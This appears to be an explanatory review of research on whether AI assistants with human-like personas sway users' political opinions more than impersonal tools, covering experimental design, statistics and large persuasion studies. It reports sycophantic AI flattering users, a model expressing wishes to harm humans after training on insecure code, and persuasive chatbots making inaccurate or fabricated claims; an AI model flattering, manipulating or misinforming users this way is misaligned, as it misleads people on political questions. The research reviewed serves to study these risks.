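# Do AI assistants with a persona influence users' politics more than impersonal tools?

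## Personas, impersonal tools and how political influence is measured

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a document continues. Most assistants write in the first person, have a name and a recognisable tone, and can remember things about the user between conversations. A search page or an autocomplete box does none of this. People put political questions to both kinds of system, and researchers have begun to study how much the answers change their opinions. It is harder to test whether the human-like features add to that effect. No published experiment seems to have compared a complete persona with an impersonal tool and tracked political attitudes over weeks or months, so the evidence has to come from studies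 that each cover part of the question.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant called Ada whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Ada greets her by name, remembers that she runs a small café, expresses sympathy about her costs, and then says it would lean towards a rise, giving two reasons. A search page for the same question gives her four links: a forecast of job losses, a study that found few losses, and statements from a trade union and an employers' association.

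Ada has a persona, a set of features that make a system seem like a person: a name, a first-person voice, a tone, apparent opinions, memory, and sometimes a spoken voice or a face. Each of these features is a human-like cue, because it invites users to treat the system as a person. The search page is an impersonal tool, because it gives information without presenting a speaker. A written summary with no "I" in it is also an impersonal tool, even if the same language model wrote it.

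Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, sort cues into perceptual (an avatar), linguistic ("I", "maybe", "please"), behavioural (drawing up a travel plan, adapting to the user) and cognitive (signs of reasoning or doubt). Each kind varies in strength. Two dots for eyes are a weak perceptual cue, and a face modelled on a known person is a strong one. On this account, designers supply the cues and users project a mind onto the system, but they don't all project the same one. For example, one customer may treat Ada as a friend while another uses it as a database.

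### Where a persona comes from

Part of a persona comes from training, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in two stages in *The Persona Selection Model*. A model first learns to predict all kinds of text, and to do that well it has to learn to imitate the people and fictional characters in it. Developers then refine one character, "the Assistant", by rewarding some replies and discouraging others. This character is distinct from the model that produces it. According to *Open Character Training* (2025), leading companies shape the character deliberately, partly to encourage traits such as open-mindedness and partly to make the product more engaging.

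A persona can also come from instructions. A system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message, can specify a different character altogether. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used such prompts to make a single model play many roles. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the prompt from the resulting behaviour because a model may show very little of a persona by default but plenty of it when prompted.

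The interface supplies the rest of the persona, such as the name at the top of the screen or the spoken voice. Developers can change these without changing the model. They can also let users make some of the choices. In December 2025, OpenAI announced controls for ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, says ChatGPT's capabilities are the same whatever the setting. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) advises users to treat the product "less like a search box and more like a collaborator".

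Changing only the persona may still change the content of the answers. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a wish to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Their explanation is that training on an odd behaviour changes the model's estimate of what sort of character the Assistant is. If that is right, a prompt that asks for a warm friend could plausibly change which facts the model includes as well as how it phrases them. Taking a name and emoji off the screen is much easier than removing human-like behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of their work for general readers, says that such behaviour appears to be the default and that the company would not know how to train it away.

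### Conversational, human-like, opinionated

If the café owner comes away from Ada in favour of a higher minimum wage, several of Ada's properties could explain it. Ada is conversational because it can answer follow-up questions, human-like because it seems to be someone, and opinionated because it took a side. People often conflate these properties in chatbots, but something can have some of them without the others. A bank's chatbot that has no name and answers follow-up questions in terse phrases is conversational, but not human-like or opinionated. A newspaper column has a human voice and a strong opinion, but readers can't talk back to it.

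A search page can also lean politically, through the order of its links. Such a lean is a value tilt, meaning a consistent political slant in what a system says, emphasises or leaves out, whether intended or not. A value tilt pushes all users in the same direction. Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, would instead push users who already disagree, such as a café owner and a low-paid cleaner, further apart.

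Many studies compare a chatbot with a static message, a fixed text that people cannot reply to. This comparison helps show the effect of conversation, but it reveals little about the effect of human-likeness unless the two versions also differ in how much they seem to come from a speaker. If they do, the two effects are mixed.

The design of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. One issue it covered was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. The study randomly assigned participants to watch an unrelated video, watch a human advocate argue in favour for 30 to 60 seconds, or have a text conversation with a chatbot arguing the same side. Comparing the chatbot with the unrelated video gives a clean estimate of the chatbot's effect. Comparing it with the human advocate can't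 show which feature caused any difference in persuasion, because the speaker, the medium, the length and the chance to reply all differ.

### Measuring a change of mind

The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in average opinion, after exposure, between people who received the message and a control group that did not. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured it with a method that has become typical. British adults rated their agreement with three statements on a political issue, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a condition, such as a conversation with an AI instructed to persuade them, a 200-word static message, or a control with no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again.

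In large groups, random assignment makes café owners, socialists and AI sceptics about equally common in every condition, so a later gap between the groups must come from the condition or from luck. Researchers can reduce the role of luck by adjusting for each person's first set of ratings.

In a hypothetical experiment, 600 people rate the statement that the government should raise the minimum wage and are randomly assigned to three groups of 200.

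| What the group saw | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated text | 50 | 51 |
| A plain list of arguments for a rise | 50 | 57 |
| The same arguments, presented by Ada | 50 | 58.5 |

The control group rose by one point without any persuasion, so the plain list's effect is 6 points (57 minus 51), not 7. Ada's effect is 7.5 points, so the persona added 1.5 points.

Researchers also report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the list moved opinion by 0.24 standard deviations and the persona added 0.06. Researchers can then compare studies that used a 0 to 100 scale with studies that used five- or seven-point scales.

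All these numbers are averages, so a 6-point effect could mean that everybody moved a little or that one person in ten moved by 60 points. They also measure ratings rather than votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour because effects on the two do not always match in other fields. The people in the British experiments were paid crowd-workers who talked politics with an AI for nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt whether many people would keep up such a conversation unprompted.

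### The ideal experiment

To isolate the effect of a persona, an experimenter would keep the arguments the same and change only the speaker, as in the invented example. Everyone would read the same facts in the same order, but only some people would get the name, the greeting and the first-person voice. Testing whether a persona makes a value tilt matter more would take four groups: slanted and balanced content, each with and without the persona. The experimenter would then compare the effect of the slant with the persona to its effect without it. If slanted content moves opinion by 5 points more than balanced content when Ada delivers it, and by 3 points more when a plain page does, the persona has increased the tilt's effect by 2 points. Ideally the experiment would run for months.

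This is feasible with fixed text, but not in live conversation, or at least not straightforward there, because each AI message depends on what the user has just written. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) represents a conversation as a sequence, $C = (A_0, R_1, A_1, R_2, \ldots)$, where the $A$s are the AI's messages and the $R$s are the person's replies. The researcher randomly assigns a condition $Z$, for instance a prompt that tells the AI to be friendly. Randomisation makes $Z$ independent of the person's traits, $U$, but the conversation $C$ still depends on both $Z$ and $U$, and $U$ also affects $Y$, the person's opinion at the end.

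In one illustration, an AI is instructed to be uncivil. A 40-year-old therapist calms the conversation down, and it ends up fairly polite. A 22-year-old internet troll answers with an insult, and the hostility escalates. Both users are in the same experimental condition, so a researcher who compares heated conversations with calm ones to measure the effect of incivility is largely comparing different kinds of people.

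The experiment identifies $E[Y(z) - Y(z')]$, the average difference in final opinion between people assigned to one condition and the same people assigned to the other. If the system behaves consistently across participants, this is also the effect of deploying one system instead of another. It may include effects beyond that of friendliness itself. A friendly Ada may draw longer replies from people and keep them talking longer, and so present more arguments, which would contribute to the measured difference. This total effect is probably the right number for a company or regulator deciding whether the friendly version should exist, but it isn't enough to work out why that version persuades. Adjusting for the number of arguments afterwards doesn't easily solve this, because that number also depends on how talkative or sympathetic the users were.

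Fresh and Shin suggest some partial remedies. Experimenters can randomise a single message at a chosen point, so that people who have had the same conversation so far get either a warm or a plain reply. This measures the effect of warmth only at that point. They can also restrict the AI to a fixed menu of replies, which makes the conversation less realistic. With either remedy, a line such as "I understand your concern" can still come across as sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after a dismissive one, and warmer wording may also sound more or less expert. In long studies of commercial assistants, the product may also change halfway through.

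### When no difference shows up

In the invented example, the persona added 1.5 points, but with 200 people per group the uncertainty is large. If the calculation ignores the earlier ratings, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −3.4 to +6.4 points. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. It also includes 6 points, which would mean the persona had doubled the effect of the arguments.

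A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect and all the other assumptions held (*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, 2026). A high p-value means the data would be unsurprising under those assumptions, but it does not show that there is no effect. Researchers often assume it does. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, examined 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect" and found that almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

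An equivalence test can support the stronger claim that an effect is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 2 points in either direction, and then runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true effect is +2 or more and one against the hypothesis that it is −2 or less. If the researcher can reject both, the test supports the conclusion that the effect lies between those bounds. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives an equivalent rule, which is that at the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely inside the bounds. For Ada that interval runs from −2.6 to +5.6, so the experiment is inconclusive. With 5,000 people per group and an observed difference of half a point, it would run from −0.3 to +1.3, and the researcher could rule out an effect of 2 points. In a study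 of that size, a difference of 1.1 points would be significantly different from zero but still too small to matter by the 2-point standard.

Ruling out small effects requires large samples. Lakens calculates that a study needs about 1,713 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out effects beyond 0.1 standard deviations when the true effect is zero. That threshold equals 2.5 points on the minimum-wage scale. By the same formula, ruling out effects beyond one point takes roughly 10,700 people per group, though adjusting for participants' earlier opinions reduces this number.

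Much also depends on the bound, which researchers have to choose because the data can't determine it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the researchers planned their experiment around a smallest effect of interest of 0.15 standard deviations, about a quarter of the persuasion in their pilot, and said they had no scientific justification for the number. Someone worried about a close election might want a much tighter bound than someone who only wants to know whether a persona accounts for most of a chatbot's influence.

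There are three competing views of how a persona affects an AI assistant's political influence. The first is that a human-like persona increases it, because people respond to an assistant that seems human with the trust and liking they give other people. The second is that facts and arguments account for nearly all of the influence, so the same content persuades about equally well with or without a persona. The third is that an assistant persuades more when it seems impersonal and neutral, because many people follow what psychologists call the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and less biased than people.

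## The case that a human-like persona adds influence

People who think a persona adds influence usually argue that a human-like cue, such as Ada's greeting, sets off a social response. The café owner reacts to Ada somewhat as she would to a person, and comes to like and trust Ada more. She then checks what Ada tells her less carefully and is readier to accept that the minimum wage should rise. On this view, she would check the same two reasons more carefully if a search page gave them.

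The argument is older than language models, but they have made it more pressing. In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, Peter, Riemer and West (2025) argue that recent models often outdo people at writing persuasively and with apparent empathy (though they have no real empathy), at guessing a user's traits from text and at mimicking human conversation. If so, an assistant with a persona such as Ada can cheaply supply, at any hour, cues that used to require a person. The influence could come through perceived agency (the impression that a system has intentions and acts on its own), warmth (the impression that it is friendly and means well) or apparent expertise.

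### Perceived agency

The classic source, *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996), draws on 35 studies to argue that people apply the social rules of everyday life to computers and television. Reeves and Nass took known findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the findings still held. For example, people tend to be polite about someone's work when that person asks their opinion of it. Similarly, participants rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked the questions than when a different computer did.

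On this account, the response is automatic because human brains evolved when anything that behaved socially was a person. Treating a talking machine as a mere tool takes effort that people rarely keep up, especially when tired or busy. Reeves and Nass found the same responses in children, students, business people and technology experts. They think these people knew that computers aren't human and that responding to them socially makes no sense, but did so anyway, typically without realising it. If that is right, Ada's opinion can have some influence on the café owner even if the owner doesn't believe that Ada has a mind.

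The politeness result also complicates measuring that pull. Participants gave a more favorable evaluation when reporting to one computer than when reporting to another, so at least some of the effect was on what they reported rather than what they thought. An experimenter should therefore ask for participants' views on the minimum wage outside the conversation with Ada.

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) tested whether people would follow a computer's advice. Fifty-six students ranked 12 items, including a flashlight and a mirror, by their importance for surviving in a desert. They then exchanged comments on each item with a computer and ranked the items again. The computer's ranking was a fixed reshuffling of the student's own, so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement, and the computer's comments were the same for all students. Only the instructions differed.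 The researchers told half the students that they and the "blue computer" were the blue team, and the other half that they were working as individuals. Independently of this, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count.

Students who shared an evaluation with the computer moved their rankings closer to the computer's. The reported statistics imply a large difference, about 0.9 standard deviations. These students also rated the identical comments as friendlier and of higher quality. The team label had no detectable effect on any measure. Nass and colleagues doubt that the sample was too small to reveal one, but with only 28 students per group, the data are still compatible with an effect of half a standard deviation.

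This supports the case for personas less than it might seem to. The same words influenced people more when they felt they had a common stake with the machine, but a shared evaluation is not a human-like cue. The label, which comes closer to one, made no visible difference.

The same group found other social responses to computers. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, used a few cues to make a computer seem dominant or submissive, and their 48 participants responded much as people respond to dominant or submissive humans. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that users gave more help to a computer that had already helped them than to a different one. Users might similarly return the favour to an assistant that has just rewritten the café's menu by being more receptive to what it says about wages.

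Reeves and Nass stress that very simple text and pictures, on ordinary equipment, are enough to produce social responses. This supports the first step of the argument, but it also weakens the case that personas matter. A search page may already produce some of the response, and adding a name and a tone of voice may not increase it much. The founding experiments mostly varied what a computer did or what people believed about their relation to it, not how human-like it seemed.

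A chatbot might have more influence if people think it is human. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a chatbot ask 790 online workers to give part of their $2 payment to the charity Save the Children. Half saw the name "Jessie" next to each message and half saw "Jessie (bot)". The researchers also varied the opening questions, some of which were personal ("Do you have kids?"). About 45% of participants donated. Those who said afterwards that they had been talking to a human had about 1.55 times the odds of donating that the others had, equivalent to roughly 52% donating rather than 41%. The personal questions also worked better on people who thought Jessie was human.

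Donations of real money are better evidence of influence than ratings of a chatbot's charm. But Shi and colleagues randomised only the chatbot's label, which hardly affected whether people thought it was human: 36% of those who saw "Jessie (bot)" thought they had talked to a human, compared with 34% of those who saw "Jessie". The label also had no clear effect on donations in the whole sample. People who took Jessie for a human may have donated more because their conversations went more smoothly or because they were more trusting to begin with. Among participants who believed the label they saw, "Jessie (bot)" was associated with fewer donations, but selecting people by what they believed after the conversation undoes the randomisation.

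*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence that believing a partner is human matters, at least for closeness. In two randomised experiments, 492 people did a text version of an exercise in which strangers get to know each other through personal questions. AI partners created more closeness than human partners in emotionally engaging conversations, but only if the researchers had labelled the AI as human. Ada's users know that it is software, so it would not get this advantage. An experiment in Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation* also found that participants behaved differently towards computers and humans.

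Research on mind perception, which studies how people attribute intentions and feelings to others, makes it less likely that perceived agency produces trust. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared artificial agents with human partners who performed equally well. People attributed much less capacity for intentional action to the artificial agents and found them somewhat less likeable and competent, but trusted them about as much as the humans. The evidence for equal trust was strong for behaviour, such as relying on a partner under uncertainty, but ambiguous for self-reported trust.

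So people can apparently trust a system without seeing much of a mind in it. One of Zhou and colleagues' results is more favourable to the persona view. Artificial agents were less likeable than humans when the two looked different, but not clearly less likeable when they looked alike. This result comes from comparing separate studies, though, which may also have differed in other ways.

### Warmth

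The case for warmth rests on a well-known model proposed by Susan Fiske and colleagues, in which people judge each other mainly on warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence (the ability to carry intentions out). A listener has less reason to suspect a hidden motive if the speaker seems warm, or a mistake if the speaker seems competent. The café owner might assume that anyone who wants a higher minimum wage doesn't care about small businesses. Ada could remove that suspicion by sympathising about the owner's costs before making any argument.

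A computer can seem warm just by praising people. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. People in the flattery group knew that the compliments were unrelated to their performance, but they still felt better, thought they had performed better and thought more highly of the computer than people who got neutral feedback. They responded much like those who got sincere praise. With roughly 14 people per group, the size of these effects is very uncertain. The study also measured mood and liking, not whether people agreed with anything the computer recommended.

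*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed real conflicts from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends, for instance by apologising. Their judgement changed, but towards a view that people are usually happy to accept. Agreeing with a café owner who is sceptical of a higher minimum wage would make it harder to persuade her to support one. The effects also held when the researchers controlled for the style of the replies and for where people thought the replies came from, which suggests that the agreement itself mattered more than a human-like manner.

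*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. The 115 participants, mostly students, each had 18 interactions with the chatbot. For about half of them, prompts set the chatbot's warmth and competence each to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the rest, prompts did the same with cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two interactions. The table shows how much the average rating rose when a quality went from minimal to maximal.

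| Quality | Rise in human-likeness | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No clear effect | 2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No clear effect |

Warmth and cognitive empathy raised both trust in the chatbot and how human it seemed, as the persona view predicts. But competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, without making the chatbot seem any more human. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human without raising trust. Seeming human and being trusted are therefore partly separate, and a designer could increase one without the other.

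Raising the chatbot's warmth from minimal to medium increased trust somewhat, but raising it further added almost nothing. It isn't obvious which of these levels corresponds to an impersonal tool. A chatbot with minimal warmth is still a speaker and may seem rude, whereas a search page seems neither polite nor rude. Each participant also saw every combination in turn, which would have made the differences easy to notice.

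Participants also rated the warmest chatbot 0.40 points more competent than the coldest, and the most competent one 0.86 points warmer than the least competent. This gives the persona view some support, because friendliness may also increase apparent expertise. The topics were biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living and relationships. The chatbot seemed more human on the last two, which are more personal, but participants did not trust it more on them. Kadambi and colleagues did not test current political issues or measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

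### Expertise and source credibility

The best early evidence on how a speaker affects opinions concerns source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy the audience considers the speaker. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students a booklet of four articles on controversial topics and changed only the names of the sources. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic-powered submarine. Some students read that it came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer as trustworthy, and 1% had rated *Pravda* as trustworthy.

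For the main analysis, Hovland and Weiss used the 61 students who were present at every stage. They counted how often a student's opinion moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracted how often it moved away. The net figure was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Yet the students learned about the same amount from both, answering 84% and 81.5% of factual questions correctly. Hovland and Weiss inferred that readers learn a distrusted source's argument but are less likely to accept it. The persona view depends on this distinction between learning and acceptance. If Ada's manner makes the café owner less guarded, she could learn the same two facts from Ada as from a plain page but give them more weight when they come from Ada.

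*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of studies, concludes that more credible sources generally persuade people more, although under some conditions high credibility makes a source less persuasive.

However, the contrast between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* in these experiments is far greater than any a designer is likely to produce by giving an assistant like Ada a name and a friendly tone. The effect also varied by topic. On the submarine, the net change was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*, but on the future of cinemas the distrusted source produced a slightly larger change.

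Hovland and Weiss also didn't test a version without a named source, so, as they point out, they can't tell whether the trusted names increased persuasion or the distrusted ones reduced it. An impersonal tool is close to that missing version. If most of the gap came from distrust of *Pravda*, a likeable persona would add little to a tool that nobody distrusts.

Expertise also depends less on a persona than the other qualities do. Ada can seem expert by reasoning aloud in a measured tone, but the search page can seem expert too if it puts a university's name next to a link.

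Even the large gap of 1951 had disappeared four weeks later, when Hovland and Weiss gave the students the same questionnaire again. Opinion change had fallen from 23.0% to 12.3% for the trusted sources and risen from 6.6% to 14.0% for the distrusted ones. They call the rise the sleeper effect and explain it by suggesting that people stop connecting an argument with its source faster than they forget the argument. An advantage that depends on who is speaking could disappear in the same way.

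### Human-like cues in text chatbots

Unlike most of the founding experiments, many newer ones compare chatbots that have more human-like cues with chatbots that have fewer. Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, combined 800 results from 142 papers on text chatbots, with 41,642 participants. The average effect was $g = 0.36$ (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.44).

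The statistic $g$, called Hedges' $g$, is a difference in standard deviations with a small correction:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are the average responses to the more and the less human-like chatbot, $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes. Small studies tend to exaggerate differences, and the term in brackets corrects for this. It is 0.98 with 20 people per group and practically 1 in large studies.

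By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If people rate their trust from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of 0.36 is about half a point. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the more human-like chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the plainer one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval from 0.27 to 0.44 is only for the average effect, so individual studies can have true effects well outside it.

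Klein's average of 0.36 is good evidence that human-like cues affect how people respond, but weaker evidence of influence, because it combines six kinds of outcome: attitudes, perceptions, feelings, rapport, trust and behaviour. The cues improved these outcomes to varying degrees and under different conditions, and the average can't show how much they changed behaviour in particular. In a hypothetical case, equal numbers of results averaging 0.6 for perceptions and 0.12 for behaviour would also give 0.36. The attitudes need not be political, since someone can come to view a bank's chatbot more favourably without changing their opinions about banks.

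*Bridging the trust gap*, another meta-analysis, found that the link between human-likeness and trust was weaker in more individualist cultures. Britain and the United States are usually considered individualist, so the worldwide average may overstate the link for the British and American participants in many studies of AI and political persuasion.

### From trust to a changed opinion

Much of the research on human-like chatbots comes from marketing. *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* (2023), for example, is about shoppers. A shopper who takes a chatbot's advice on a coffee machine usually has no existing loyalty and can return the machine. A political opinion may be tied to a party, friends and years of habit, and the café owner also has to consider her wage bill.

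*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pooled 327 studies that compared robots, chatbots and algorithms with human staff. Customers tended to rate the automated agents less favourably, but they chose or bought from them about as readily. This suggests that people could like an assistant more without being more persuaded by it.

The effect may also shrink at each step from persona to trust to opinion. Suppose a persona raises trust by 0.36 standard deviations, and each extra standard deviation of trust moves opinion by 0.1 standard deviations. The persona would then move opinion by 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036 standard deviations, or 0.9 points on the minimum-wage scale. The 0.1 is invented, and the true figure could be higher or lower. An experiment would need about 12,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, unless it adjusted for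 earlier opinions. A smaller study could easily detect the increase in trust but miss the resulting change in opinion.

There is evidence that liking a speaker can change opinions directly, and it gives some idea of when this happens. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) had students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave either two or six arguments for a proposal, such as replacing semesters with trimesters. Some students expected to discuss that proposal at a later session, which gave them a reason to think hard about it, while others expected to discuss something else.

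Students who expected to discuss the proposal changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Likability did affect the other students' opinions, but the number of arguments did not. In a second experiment, one argument from a likable speaker moved the less involved students more than five arguments from an unlikable one. By this logic, Ada's friendliness should have little effect on the café owner, who has to pay the wages, and more on somebody who has no stake and asks in passing. Many people have no stake in many political questions, so the persona view could be right about a large share of everyday conversations even if it is wrong about the ones people care about most.

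Chaiken's unlikable speaker insulted his audience, so the comparison again lacks a neutral baseline. Her results also suggest that opinion changes due to liking the speaker had faded more than those due to the arguments when an interviewer telephoned the students about ten days later. But her students read the speaker's words only once, while the café owner may talk to Ada again tomorrow.

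## The case that facts and arguments do the work

On the second view, the café owner changes her mind about the minimum wage because of the reasons she reads, and it matters little who seems to be giving them. Ada can find relevant claims, state them clearly within seconds and answer each objection with more claims. People who hold this view can accept that a warm persona makes an assistant more likeable, and even more trusted, but they doubt that this affects political opinions much.

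If facts and arguments account for most of an AI's political influence, removing its facts should greatly reduce that influence, while making it less friendly should have little effect. Several large experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on these predictions. Most varied what the AI said but not its persona, so they are better evidence that content matters than that persona doesn't.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

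The largest of these projects is a set of three British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Between December 2024 and May 2025, tens of thousands of adults had more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with 19 language models about political issues drawn from a list of 707. The researchers varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and the information it was given about the user. The table gives the average gain from each change, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

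| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's first stage of training | 1.59 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |

The effect of scale in the first row holds less well for commercial models, which companies finish training in different ways. Among those models, the gain from ten times the computation was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, supposedly equal in size, differed by 3.50 points. That is more than the trend predicts for a model trained with a hundred times the computation of the largest ones then available.

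The two versions differed in their post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two post-training methods of their own. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues had almost no effect. The other method used a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised a small open-source model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. At most, post-training made a model 51% more persuasive.

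The instructions given to the AIs are better evidence about the role of facts. Each AI received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, which only told the AI to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.34 points. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence produced the largest effect, 10.60 points, or 27% more than the basic one. The prompts for deep canvassing and moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic one. In deep canvassing, the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens to them. Moral reframing ties a position to the listener's own values. Both resemble what a sympathetic friend might do, so their weaker results are evidence against the idea that an AI persuades mainly by making people feel understood.

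Personalisation also had little effect. Some models received the participant's initial rating and reasons, and others also got details such as age, party and trust in AI, but no method added as much as one point. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had already found, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, that messages GPT-4 tailored to individual readers were, on the whole, statistically no more persuasive than its untargeted ones. This evidence only partly applies to an assistant's memory, because choosing arguments to suit a café owner is different from letting her see that Ada remembers the café.

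To find out why some prompts worked better, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more of these claims persuaded more. The correlation was 0.76, though its interval is very wide (0.05 to 0.99), and each additional claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across all conditions, the density of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and for 75% among commercial models.

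These figures don't rule out other causes. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may change other things. For example, it may make the AI sound more expert, though sounding expert would not require a persona.

The claims also don't have to be true to persuade. The researchers rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not, using another AI that they validated against professional fact-checkers. But the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% with other prompts to 62% with the information prompt, and GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They made about 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

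When the researchers told one large model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the paper's senior authors, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are not more compelling than the truth. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that he suspects a model pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of accurate ones.

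### Conversation against a static message

In two of the British experiments, some participants read a 200-word static message written by the same AI instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the static message by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. The static messages therefore moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as conversation did.

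The conversations averaged seven turns, enough for an AI to present much more than fits in 200 words and to answer a participant's particular doubts. At 0.30 points per claim, ten extra claims would account for the remaining third, which supporters of the persona view might attribute to the feeling of talking to someone. This calculation is rough and treats a correlation as a cause, but it shows that the advantage of conversation needn't be social.

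The advantage may not be universal either. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) studied controversial issues in the United States and found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments were larger, so they had a better chance of detecting a difference of three points.

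A month after the first British experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. This fits the view that people had learned something, since older experiments by Hovland and Weiss and by Chaiken suggest that a speaker's influence fades faster than the influence of the arguments. But everyone in the follow-up had talked to the same kind of chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether the remaining effect came from the speaker or the arguments.

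### Taking the facts away

If facts are what persuade people, an AI that isn't allowed to use them should fail to persuade. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this during real election campaigns and reported the results in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). They randomly assigned voters to talk to a chatbot that promoted one side or the other, and measured how the voters' opinions of the candidates and voting intentions changed.

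The US experiment took place two months before the 2024 presidential election and had more than 2,300 participants. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Waldron reports that the shift towards Harris was about four times as large as the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

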